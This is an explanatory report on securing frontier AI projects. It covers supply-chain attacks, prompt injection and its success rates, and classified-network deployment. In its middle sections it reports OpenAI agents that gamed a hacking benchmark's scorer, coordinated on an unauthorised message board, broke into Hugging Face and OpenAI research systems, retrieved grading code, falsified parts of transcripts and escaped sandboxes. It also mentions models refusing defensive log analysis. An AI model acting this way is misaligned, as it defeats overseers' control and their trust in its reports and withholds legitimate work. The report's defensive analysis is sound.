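Suppliers can be slow to fix accidental flaws in their software. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, but not many of those they had reported privately (Matthews 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

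The victim of a malicious update installs the attack itself, often automatically and from a source it has trusted for years. Updating quickly protects a project against accidental flaws but makes it more likely to install a malicious version before anyone notices.

This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use AI models from many different companies. A group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security problems, on March 19, and tools from the security company Checkmarx on March 23, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built a new version. The security company Trend Micro says the compromised scanner gave the attackers the keys to publish their own LiteLLM releases. Trivy still ran its usual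 scan afterward, so its output looked normal.

On March 24 TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) reports that they were online for about 40 minutes, but Red Sky Alliance, another security group, says about three hours. LiteLLM had roughly three million downloads a day, which averages about 80,000 in 40 minutes or 375,000 in three hours. Many of these would have been of older, safe versions.

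The security company SOCRadar notes that one of the malicious files ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Many victims wouldn't have known they had the package, because other tools install it for their own use, including MLflow, which engineers use to track machine-learning experiments. The malware collected passwords and access keys, including keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so victims had to replace every password and key it could have reached, as well as delete the package. Help Net Security also quotes advice to rebuild affected machines from a clean state.

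JavaScript packages have the same weakness. In September 2025, attackers tricked a programmer into giving them access to the account that published chalk, debug and other small packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The attackers published malicious versions that tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Those versions were gone within hours.

Both groups of attackers were apparently after money, and they hit so many people at once that someone soon noticed. A state that wanted to sabotage one AI project could write an update that did nothing except on that project's machines. It could also be much more patient. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, only because some logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The person who planted it had spent more than two years doing useful work on the tool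 to win its maintainer's trust.

An attacker can get in through a supplier's account without needing a flaw in the project's own software or an update to it. An IT support company, for example, may have a password that works every day, and an attacker who steals it looks like the supplier. The unauthorized group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April used access meant for a contractor.

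### How researchers entered Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. Neither company has named the suppliers or described the flaws.

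According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents accessed salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral did the work under an Anthropic program for outside security testers, and says it looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and didn't disclose all of its testing. Anthropic also says its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

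Anthropic also says the 12-hour figure is misleading, because the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software and only then turned to other companies' products (Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*). If so, the case is some evidence that Anthropic's own code has become harder to attack. But it is weak evidence about an attack by a state, which would have more people and time than a new startup.

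Cathedral is not known to have reached anything that would have let it damage a training run. But a saboteur could learn from meeting transcripts and messages who runs the training, when an important run begins and which problems the engineers already expect. The engineers would be slow to recognize sabotage that looked like one of those problems. A rival government could also learn from these records how close the project is to automating its research, which might persuade it to attack sooner.

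Anthropic responded by switching off the software involved, and found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws (Batista, 2026, *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas*). A company can manage for a while without a recruiting tool, but it couldn't respond to a flaw in a chip driver the same way, because it needs the driver to train a model.

### Private copies and slower updates

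A project can keep copies of all the outside packages it uses on its own server and let its machines install software only from there. A malicious update then can't reach the training cluster until someone at the project adds it to that server.

Setting this up takes fairly little work, but keeping it up to date takes a lot. Suppose a project uses 3,000 packages, each updated once a month, and an engineer needs half an hour to check and test each update. That takes 1,500 hours a month, the work of more than nine full-time engineers. AI agents could do most of it. The server is also an obvious target, because the whole cluster installs software from it. OpenAI's test agents took over a server of this kind in June 2026.

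Waiting before installing updates also helps. A project that waited a week before installing each release would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and chalk, but not the compromised version of xz, which was public for about five weeks before anyone noticed. Waiting also leaves ordinary flaws unpatched for longer, and attackers can now turn a published fix into an exploit within hours.

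The project could have AI read every update and install only the urgent security fixes early. Attackers would then try to disguise malicious updates as urgent fixes, so the AI would have to confirm that the flaw was real and that the update did nothing but fix it. Checking a fix is much easier than judging a whole program, because it is often only a few lines long. The Trivy case shows that the checking tools need protection too, so the project should run them on isolated machines that hold no passwords or publishing keys.

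Several projects could share the work of checking software. The US military already keeps lists of software libraries approved for classified work, and Harris and Harris want it to add those that AI companies use. They admit that the reviews would have to be quick enough not to hold back research. A shared list would also give attackers a strong reason to get a malicious package past the reviewers, since every project that uses the list might then install it.

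### Rewriting outside code

AI can also replace outside code. A project often uses only a small part of a large package, and an AI could write a short substitute for just that part. Nevo wants DARPA to expand TRACTOR, a program for translating software from C into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Nevo also wants DARPA to develop ways to replace insecure packages with verified ones.

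Thousands of companies have run PyTorch and reported its mistakes, but only the project would test a private replacement. A small numerical error in the replacement could spoil a training run as thoroughly as sabotage would. Engineers could run both versions and compare the results, but that uses chips they need for research. They would probably do better to rewrite the small packages that handle passwords and files, and keep the established code for the mathematics.

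The project can ask the supplier of closed software for the source code. A customer that spends billions of dollars on chips has some bargaining power, and a government has more. But the supplier has a good reason to refuse, because a rival could steal the code from any customer that has a copy. Even with the source code, the project may need the chip's maker to sign the repaired version, because many chips run only software that carries the maker's digital signature.

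Engineers can search closed programs for flaws without the source, though this is harder. Nevo recommends that the US National Security Agency give AI companies better techniques for this kind of search, and that DARPA work on ways to alter compiled programs directly. A rival that can get the same chips can also search the same programs for flaws, even if the source is secret.

The project can make many of the remaining programs less dangerous by separating them from the training cluster. Staff can use ordinary office software as long as nobody can use it to reach the model weights or the training code. Separation is probably the cheapest protection, but it doesn't help with drivers, management chips or cooling controllers, which have to be connected to the machines they run.

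### Public fixes and private ones

If the leader's AI finds a serious flaw in Linux, the project can repair its own copy that afternoon, but then it has to decide whether to tell anyone.

If the project tells Linux's maintainers about a flaw, they can fix it for everyone. The fix protects the project's power company and cloud provider, but also the rival's AI project. Publishing it also puts anyone who hasn't updated in more danger.

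If the project fixes a flaw privately and doesn't report it, its suppliers stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. The project also has to maintain the fix alone. If it has 500 private fixes and each new version of Linux breaks a tenth of them, its engineers have to redo 50 fixes every time, and missing one can reopen a flaw without anyone noticing. The country's intelligence agencies may still want the flaw kept secret, because they could use it against the rival.

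The project can avoid much of this dilemma by repairing its own copy first and then reporting the flaw, but suppliers that install updates slowly are still a problem. If a power company updates its controllers only every six months, it will install a newly published fix about three months late on average. The project could warn the company before the fix is published, so that the company can at least disconnect the affected equipment, but each early warning makes a leak more likely.

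Unfixed flaws also pile up. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, and open-source maintainers have patched only a small share of those reported to them. A list of the unpatched flaws would be very useful to a saboteur, so whoever keeps one has to protect it almost as carefully as model weights. Anthropic now sends some reports to maintainers without first checking them by hand, if the maintainers agree (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to find the mistakes in them.

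A leader that cares mainly about its own safety should probably report most flaws in widely used software, because it depends on many organizations, such as power companies, that run the same software. The fixes would also protect the rival, but that doesn't make the leader's project easier to attack. The leader has more reason to keep quiet about flaws in specialized training software, such as the libraries that connect thousands of chips. Power companies don't use these libraries, so a public fix would mostly help other AI projects, including the rival's.

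### How much a state could replace in two years

AI has made it practical to read all this code. At the speed of Fort's cheap scanner, an AI could read 100 million lines in less than six days. A thorough search with a stronger model would take longer and cost far more, but a state could easily afford it. Testing the repairs is slower because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and the project needs those chips for research.

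With a near-AGI system, a state could probably take control of nearly all the open-source code on a training cluster within a year by keeping private copies, checking every change and replacing the packages that caused the most trouble. Drivers might take one to two years if the chipmaker cooperated fully, and much longer if it didn't. Management chips and building controls would probably come last, because engineers have to test each change on real equipment and replace some of the older devices. Better software can't remove anything a supplier has built into the hardware.

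Published estimates are less optimistic. An expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new data centers. Nevo's plan for reaching SL5 allows two to three years. Both estimates cover staff and buildings as well as software, and were made before AI could do so much of the engineering. AI should greatly shorten the software work, but it won't get a new data center built much sooner.

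With the replacement, the project would also depend on far fewer outside programmers, but much more on the AI that wrote and approved the new code. An attacker who could influence that AI might get the same hidden flaw into hundreds of packages at once.

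## Do the project's own AI agents give attackers new ways in?

The project's own AI agents do give attackers new ways in. An agent that writes code and runs experiments needs access to the project's systems, and an outsider may be able to influence it just by writing something it will read. No software update fully removes that weakness. Agents can also break into systems without outside help, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. But a project can restrict and watch its agents far more closely than its staff, so the danger depends heavily on the limits it sets.

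### What agents add to the attack surface

An agent asked to speed up a training program might read recent papers, download and run a stranger's code, change the project's own program and ask a second agent to test the result. It reads a lot of outside material and holds credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that let it reach the project's code and chips. If it makes a bad change, another agent may build on it within seconds.

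Human researchers do all this too, but much more slowly. Suppose a project runs 10,000 agents, each taking 100 actions an hour. If people spent one minute checking each action, the project would need almost 17,000 reviewers on duty at all times. Two reviewers could check one action in 10,000, so software has to choose which actions people see.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. For example, a web page about training methods might include a sentence telling any AI that reads it to change a certain setting. A person would find this instruction odd and ignore it. A modern agent usually ignores it too, but sometimes follows it.

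Programmers have largely solved an older problem that looks similar. Some websites used to insert whatever a visitor typed directly into a database command, so a visitor could type a command instead of a name and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as one stream of text, and any part of that text can affect what it does next. Developers can train it to give its owner's instructions more weight, which makes it less likely to obey instructions planted in a web page but doesn't rule it out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, might never be completely fixed.

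The closing-window argument depends on defenders gaining a lasting advantage, which they can do only if the number of flaws is limited. But attackers can word an instruction in a practically unlimited number of ways. After training a model to resist a thousand of them, developers can't tell how many others would still work. A near-AGI system might become as hard to fool as a careful person, but careful people sometimes fall for scams too.

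### How often injection works

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts they get. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million injection attempts against 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. But when the researchers tried the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

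Anthropic has published similar figures for two of its models:

| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, various agent tasks (November 2025) | 1 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, various agent tasks (November 2025) | 10 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, various agent tasks (November 2025) | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a desktop computer, with extra safeguards (February 2026) | 200 | 57% |
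| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code (February 2026) | 200 | 0% |

If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The result for coding is encouraging, since agents in an AI project spend much of their time writing code. But a state could make far more than 200 attempts and use better attacks.

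A rival can also practice in private if the project's agents run on a model that anyone can buy access to, or one whose weights the rival has stolen. The rival can test thousands of messages on it and plant only the one that works best, so the rates for 100 or 200 attempts are a better guide to this threat than the rate for one. A leader can make such practice harder by using an unreleased model, as long as nobody steals it.

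### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Since some injections will succeed, the project has to limit what an agent can do afterward. The programmer Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could by default contact only websites on an approved list. The restriction was meant to stop planted text from making the agent send a user's files to an attacker, but researchers found a way to get files out through one of those sites.

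Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. But a saboteur needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can change something important.

A project can give these two abilities to different agents. One agent reads the web, has no credentials, and reports its findings to a second agent in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. The second agent can change the code but never sees the web pages. An attacker can still make the first agent report a false number, but can't send the second one an instruction. This works well for looking up a measurement, but projects often want an agent to understand a new research paper, and it works badly for that.

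### How OpenAI's agents began working together

No foreign state was behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to attack a program through a particular flaw. Of these tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all got their software packages from the same internal server, and many used the same credential for it. During training in May, one agent couldn't find a file, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply.

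Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used a new message board on the server between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending ten seconds on each would need almost five working weeks to read them.

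About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they couldn't solve honestly. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had gotten them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved.

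The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing.

OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this behavior. An agent that cheated without being caught got the same reward as it would have for honest work. Serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. Better rewards and fewer impossible tasks should help, but engineers would have to find the flawed rewards and impossible tasks among an enormous number of training tasks.

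More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds. This is worrying for prompt injection, because messages from unknown agents were enough to change what the agents were doing. The messages did offer to help them pass their own tests, so this doesn't show that a stranger could as easily have persuaded them to ruin a training run. But an outsider who managed to post on that board would have reached hundreds of capable agents already inside OpenAI.

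### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

On July 19, agents broke into OpenAI's research systems. In one test, they used a recently published flaw in Linux to take control of the machine they were running on and then moved to others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that in a separate test the same day, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. They gained control of a cluster and reached credentials for several internal systems.

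OpenAI later added that five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A saboteur who could secretly change the grader could therefore change what the model learns. Altered test settings could also lead engineers to keep a worse model and discard a better one. The agents aren't known to have damaged a training run in this way.

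They did weaken the barrier between OpenAI and the outside world. During the earlier attack, agents had copied one of the package server's signing keys to an outside website. On July 19 they created public connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. No outsider is known to have used the key or the connections. But a rival could exploit such mistakes without controlling a project's agents, by watching for leaked keys and new connections and using them before the project noticed.

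The two attacks are weaker evidence about whether an outsider could have broken in unaided. The agents began with permission to run code on OpenAI's machines, while a foreign hacker would first have to gain access. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In later experiments, giving the models the instructions and tools from OpenAI's commercial products could cut the rate of their attacks on infrastructure by more than 99%.

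The attacks are more informative about what could happen after a break-in. OpenAI's isolation depended on shared services, and agents that took over one of them could reach much more. A state's hackers who gained control of a single test machine might have followed a similar path, probably while attracting less attention. This raises the chance of damage once an attacker has access, which is one term in the earlier formula for successful sabotage.

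The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents like OpenAI's across all the major AI companies. METR's Cotra and the other outside investigators doubt that better security controls will be enough as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

OpenAI has since rebuilt much of this isolation. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an offline environment for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models try to escape from it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI had rebuilt this environment specifically to contain such agents, so other projects probably have similar weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

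### Why teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents working together often make one another's mistakes worse instead of catching them.

In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the test measured how many sick patients the agents would miss to save money.

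With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a catch rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

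The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Together, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. Each programmer did its own part and treated the whole program as someone else's responsibility.

People can fail in the same way. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders in charge of responding to incidents still didn't understand its importance in early July.

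The experiment didn't include an attacker, and all the models were Anthropic's. But the same habit would help a saboteur whose harmful change looks fine in each part of a program and causes trouble only when the parts run together. A group chat didn't reliably help, nor did having the agents review one another's work, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

Teams did best when one agent was in charge of the whole program's safety and could change any file, and when the manager wrote down the safety requirements before work began. With both measures, teams did about as well as a single agent for nearly every model and on both programming tasks.

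An agent that can change any file is the one an attacker would most like to fool. A project could let its safety lead read everything and block any change, but not make changes itself. An attacker who fooled the lead could still delay work or get a bad change approved, but couldn't make the lead write one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with these narrower powers, so it might not work as well as one that can change files.

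### Whether agents are safer than staff

Replacing people with agents also removes some risks. A foreign intelligence service can't pay an agent or threaten its family. A project can give an agent access to only one folder for one hour, a limit that a human researcher would find very frustrating. It can also record every command the agent runs and use another model to read the agent's written reasoning as it works.

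Reading an agent's reasoning seems particularly useful, since companies can't check their employees' intentions this way. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In July, OpenAI's agents had few of these restrictions. When many agents share one credential, the credential doesn't show which agent did what, and canceling it interrupts them all. The records of what agents do also need protection, because a log is much more useful if the agent can't change it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified parts. OpenAI says this didn't affect the logs that its monitors see.

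A message that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy that reads it, whereas a rival that bribes one researcher gains only that researcher. Suppose the agent that writes a change and the agent that checks it each have a 5% chance of falling for the same planted text. If their mistakes are independent, both will fall for it only 0.25% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistake, both will fall for it 5% of the time. A project should therefore use a different model to check important changes, even if that model is slightly worse at programming.

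An agent with narrow, temporary permissions is probably a smaller risk than an employee with the usual access to the same systems. But a project that automates its research will have many more agents than it ever had employees, and will want to give them broad permissions because that makes them more useful.

### The price of keeping agents under control

After the July incidents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). A rival would want to cause this kind of delay by sabotage, but this one happened without a rival doing anything.

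Permanent limits slow research less per day but never end. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring will add 20% to the computing OpenAI needs during development. If the company had a fixed amount of computing power and its progress depended only on that, it would lose about two months of progress a year. If AI makes research 1.7 times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates for Anthropic, research would still be about 1.4 times faster with this monitoring, which preserves most of the benefit of automation.

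Human approval could slow the work much more. If an agent finishes a step in ten minutes and then waits an hour for someone to approve it, the step takes seven times as long. The delay hardly matters when the project has thousands of independent experiments to run, because the agent can start another while it waits. But in an intelligence recursion, each new model helps design the next and the steps have to happen in order, so the delay matters far more.

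The project can keep most of the speed by requiring human approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo or that weaken other protections, such as deleting saved models, changing a grader or giving an agent new permissions. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A leader with a close rival may be tempted to let the agents continue while people investigate, which would give an attacker who has fooled an agent more time to do damage.

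## Can AI defenses run inside classified and air-gapped projects?

A project can keep outsiders away from its agents and other systems by disconnecting its network from outside networks. AI defenses can work on an isolated network, but they may reach a government's classified networks many months after release because officials must approve them first. A company that isolates its own project can avoid most of that delay. Isolation also blocks many of the attacks that AI has made faster, so an isolated project with slightly older AI may be safer than a connected one with the newest AI.

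### What isolation gives and takes away

A project can be air-gapped, classified, or both. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. Data can enter only on something a person carries in, usually a disk, or through hardware that passes data in one direction. Classification legally restricts who may see information. Only people whom the government has investigated and cleared may see secret material, and the most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers.

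An air gap removes much of the advantage AI gives an attacker. AI agents take over simulated networks by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Inside an air gap, an attacker's program can't send results to a large model on the rival's chips and get new instructions back. The attacker has to send in a program that already contains all its instructions, smuggle in a small model, or run a large one on the project's own chips, where defenders may notice it. Stuxnet carried all its instructions with it, and it probably reached Iran's isolated nuclear plant on removable drives. The gap also keeps out malicious automatic updates and web pages with planted instructions, unless someone carries them in.

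Fixes also take longer to reach an air-gapped network, but the delay usually adds less risk than the air gap removes. In the earlier model of the race to find flaws, with both sides searching at the slower rate, lengthening the patch delay from two weeks to three months raises the attacker's chance of finding a given flaw in time from 55% to 73%. If the air gap lets the attacker reach the network only one time in ten, the chance that the attacker both finds the flaw in time and reaches the network is about 7%. Slow fixes matter much more once an attacker is inside the network.

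Isolated defenders also know less about current attacks. Security companies learn of new methods from their connected customers and can warn the others within minutes, while an isolated network has to wait for the next delivery of updates. Its staff may not be allowed to send a suspicious file out for analysis. The staff are also hard to replace. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

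Outside researchers can't test a secret network either, because they aren't allowed to know about it. Anthropic, by contrast, learned of the weaknesses in its business software from a startup that had broken in. As a substitute, Nevo suggests having American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords.

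### From release to a secret network

Suppose a company releases a model that is very good at spotting intruders, and an American agency wants it to guard a secret network.

The agency first needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of the system's security risks. According to *Outpaced*, Carroll's (2026) study of these approvals for CSET, an ATO covers particular people, procedures and software working together on a particular mission, so the same model needs another ATO to do a different job. No central list shows which official can approve what, and at least one defense program faced a backlog of more than a year. Several hundred security requirements usually apply, and many of the assessors who check them know little about AI.

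The officials have good reason to be slow, because they answer for breaches but not for the harm that delays cause. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical software fixes had sat waiting for approval, and believed that civilians had died because of the software's problems.

Moving the model is much quicker. Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to cross a one-way link that carries a gigabit per second. Staff can then compare digital fingerprints to confirm that nobody altered the files on the way, but it is much harder to confirm that the original was free of hidden tampering.

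The model also needs chips on the site. If one server takes a minute to investigate an alarm, the site needs seven servers to handle 10,000 alarms a day. An attack that sets off ten times as many alarms would require about 70. A connected company could rent the other 63 for a few days, but an isolated site has to own them already. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025) warns that the best models may become too expensive for defenders to run everywhere, while attackers can still afford to use them on the one part they choose to attack. A leading AI project has plenty of chips, so this is mainly a problem for the agencies and suppliers around it.

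Next, the model needs permission to read the logs. Carroll notes that if they contain compartmented intelligence, the intelligence agencies must approve as well as the military. Withholding permission can make detection much worse. In the earlier example, five unrelated oddities each occurred on a machine in one hour out of a hundred. On a network of 1,000 machines, all five would coincide by chance on the same machine in the same hour about once in 1,100 years. But if three appear only in one compartment's logs and two only in another's, an AI confined to the second compartment would see those two coincide by chance about once every ten hours, and would probably learn to ignore them.

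An AI that can read every compartment is also the most valuable thing on the network for a spy to control. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, orders its branches in its January AI strategy to keep catalogs of their data at every classification level. A defender can use a catalog to find out which logs exist, but still needs permission to read them.

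Finally, the model has to learn what is normal on this network, and engineers have to keep updating the model. A significant change may need a new review, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. Carroll says a program's manager therefore has to choose between installing the update, which risks trouble later, and delaying it for months. The engineers may also need an unclassified copy of the system for testing updates, which needs its own ATO.

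### How long approval takes

Nobody knows how long approval takes on average. Carroll looked for official figures, in public and inside the government, and found none. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects recorded times of up to 36 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that an authorization to operate (ATO) can take as long as two years, so a model may be out of date before anyone can use it (GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). A survey of 200 officials, which Defense One (2026) published as sponsored content, put the usual time at 12 to 18 months or longer, and none of the officials reported less than six months. Second Front, which paid for it, sells a platform for getting software approved, so it benefits if the ordinary process looks slow.

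In December 2025, officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be ready in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on August 31, nearly nine months after the announcement (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Contracts and engineering may explain part of the wait. But the portal handles only unclassified work, so it should be easier to approve than a secret network.

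Eight companies have agreements to put their AI on the military's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not list model versions. When the Pentagon announced the agreements on May 1, some of the companies were still finalizing contracts, and it did not say when their models would be available (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)).

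Officials have clearly described only two models as in use, ChatGPT and Grok. Both run on Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir that helps analyze intelligence and choose targets. That doesn't mean either is used to protect a secret network from intruders.

### How a delay uses up a lead

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival in AI, but a new model takes nine months to reach the classified network it is meant to defend. The leader finishes a model on January 1, 2027. The rival finishes an equally good one on July 1 and starts using it to attack. The leader's model reaches the network on October 1, so for three months the defenders face better AI than their own.

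The same thing happens with every later model if the lead and the delay stay the same. Defenders on the secret network use AI that is nine months old, while attackers use AI as good as the leader's was six months ago. The network therefore stays three months behind the attackers, even though the leader's country has the best AI in the world. At the rate AISI measured in February, AI can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long after three months.

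| Time from release to use | Defenders' position if their country leads by six months |
|---|---|
| 1 month (the Pentagon's target) | 5 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level |
| 9 months | 3 months behind |
| 18 months | 12 months behind |
| 24 months (Stanley's upper figure) | 18 months behind |

The attacker may have delays too. If the rival's hackers needed four months to get permission to use a new model, the defenders in the example would be a month ahead after all. But hackers can run their tools on rented servers that hold no secrets, so they probably need fewer approvals.

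An established system also faces shorter delays than the longest times in the table. Carroll found that nearly every claim of a very fast approval, such as an "ATO in a day", came from a program that already had an earlier approval, a working relationship with the official and automated checks. If a defender builds its system so that engineers can swap in each new model, it might have to wait the nine months only for the first one.

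### When the supplier and the state disagree

Even an approved model may become unavailable if its supplier and the government can't agree on how to use it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, and its Claude models were soon part of Maven. The company wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes. Its leaders had ordered officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days (Defense One, 2026).

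When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25 (ABC News (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic lost 2–1 and in October asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That request appears to be pending.

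The military lost one of the best models for guarding computer networks because of a disagreement over Anthropic's two conditions, which concerned weapons and surveillance rather than network defense. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview despite the ban, so at least one agency may have found the model too useful to give up.

By September 10, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved around 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. He also said that Maven had switched "months ago", so ChatGPT and Grok may have reached a classified system before they reached the unclassified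 portal. If so, how soon a system gets a new model depends more on its priority than on its level of secrecy.

A supplier can't easily switch off a model that already runs behind an air gap, but it can refuse to send the next version. The defenders then keep a working tool that becomes more outdated every month. An open-weight model avoids this problem, though the agency would have to accept a somewhat weaker one. Michael said the May agreements included open-source suppliers.

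Safeguards can lead a model to refuse defensive work even when the contract is in order. When commercial models refused to examine Hugging Face's attack logs, the company could switch to another model, but on a secret network the replacement might need its own approval. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause asking for this and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told Biddle that the document with the clause was the final contract, then withdrew the statement hours later.

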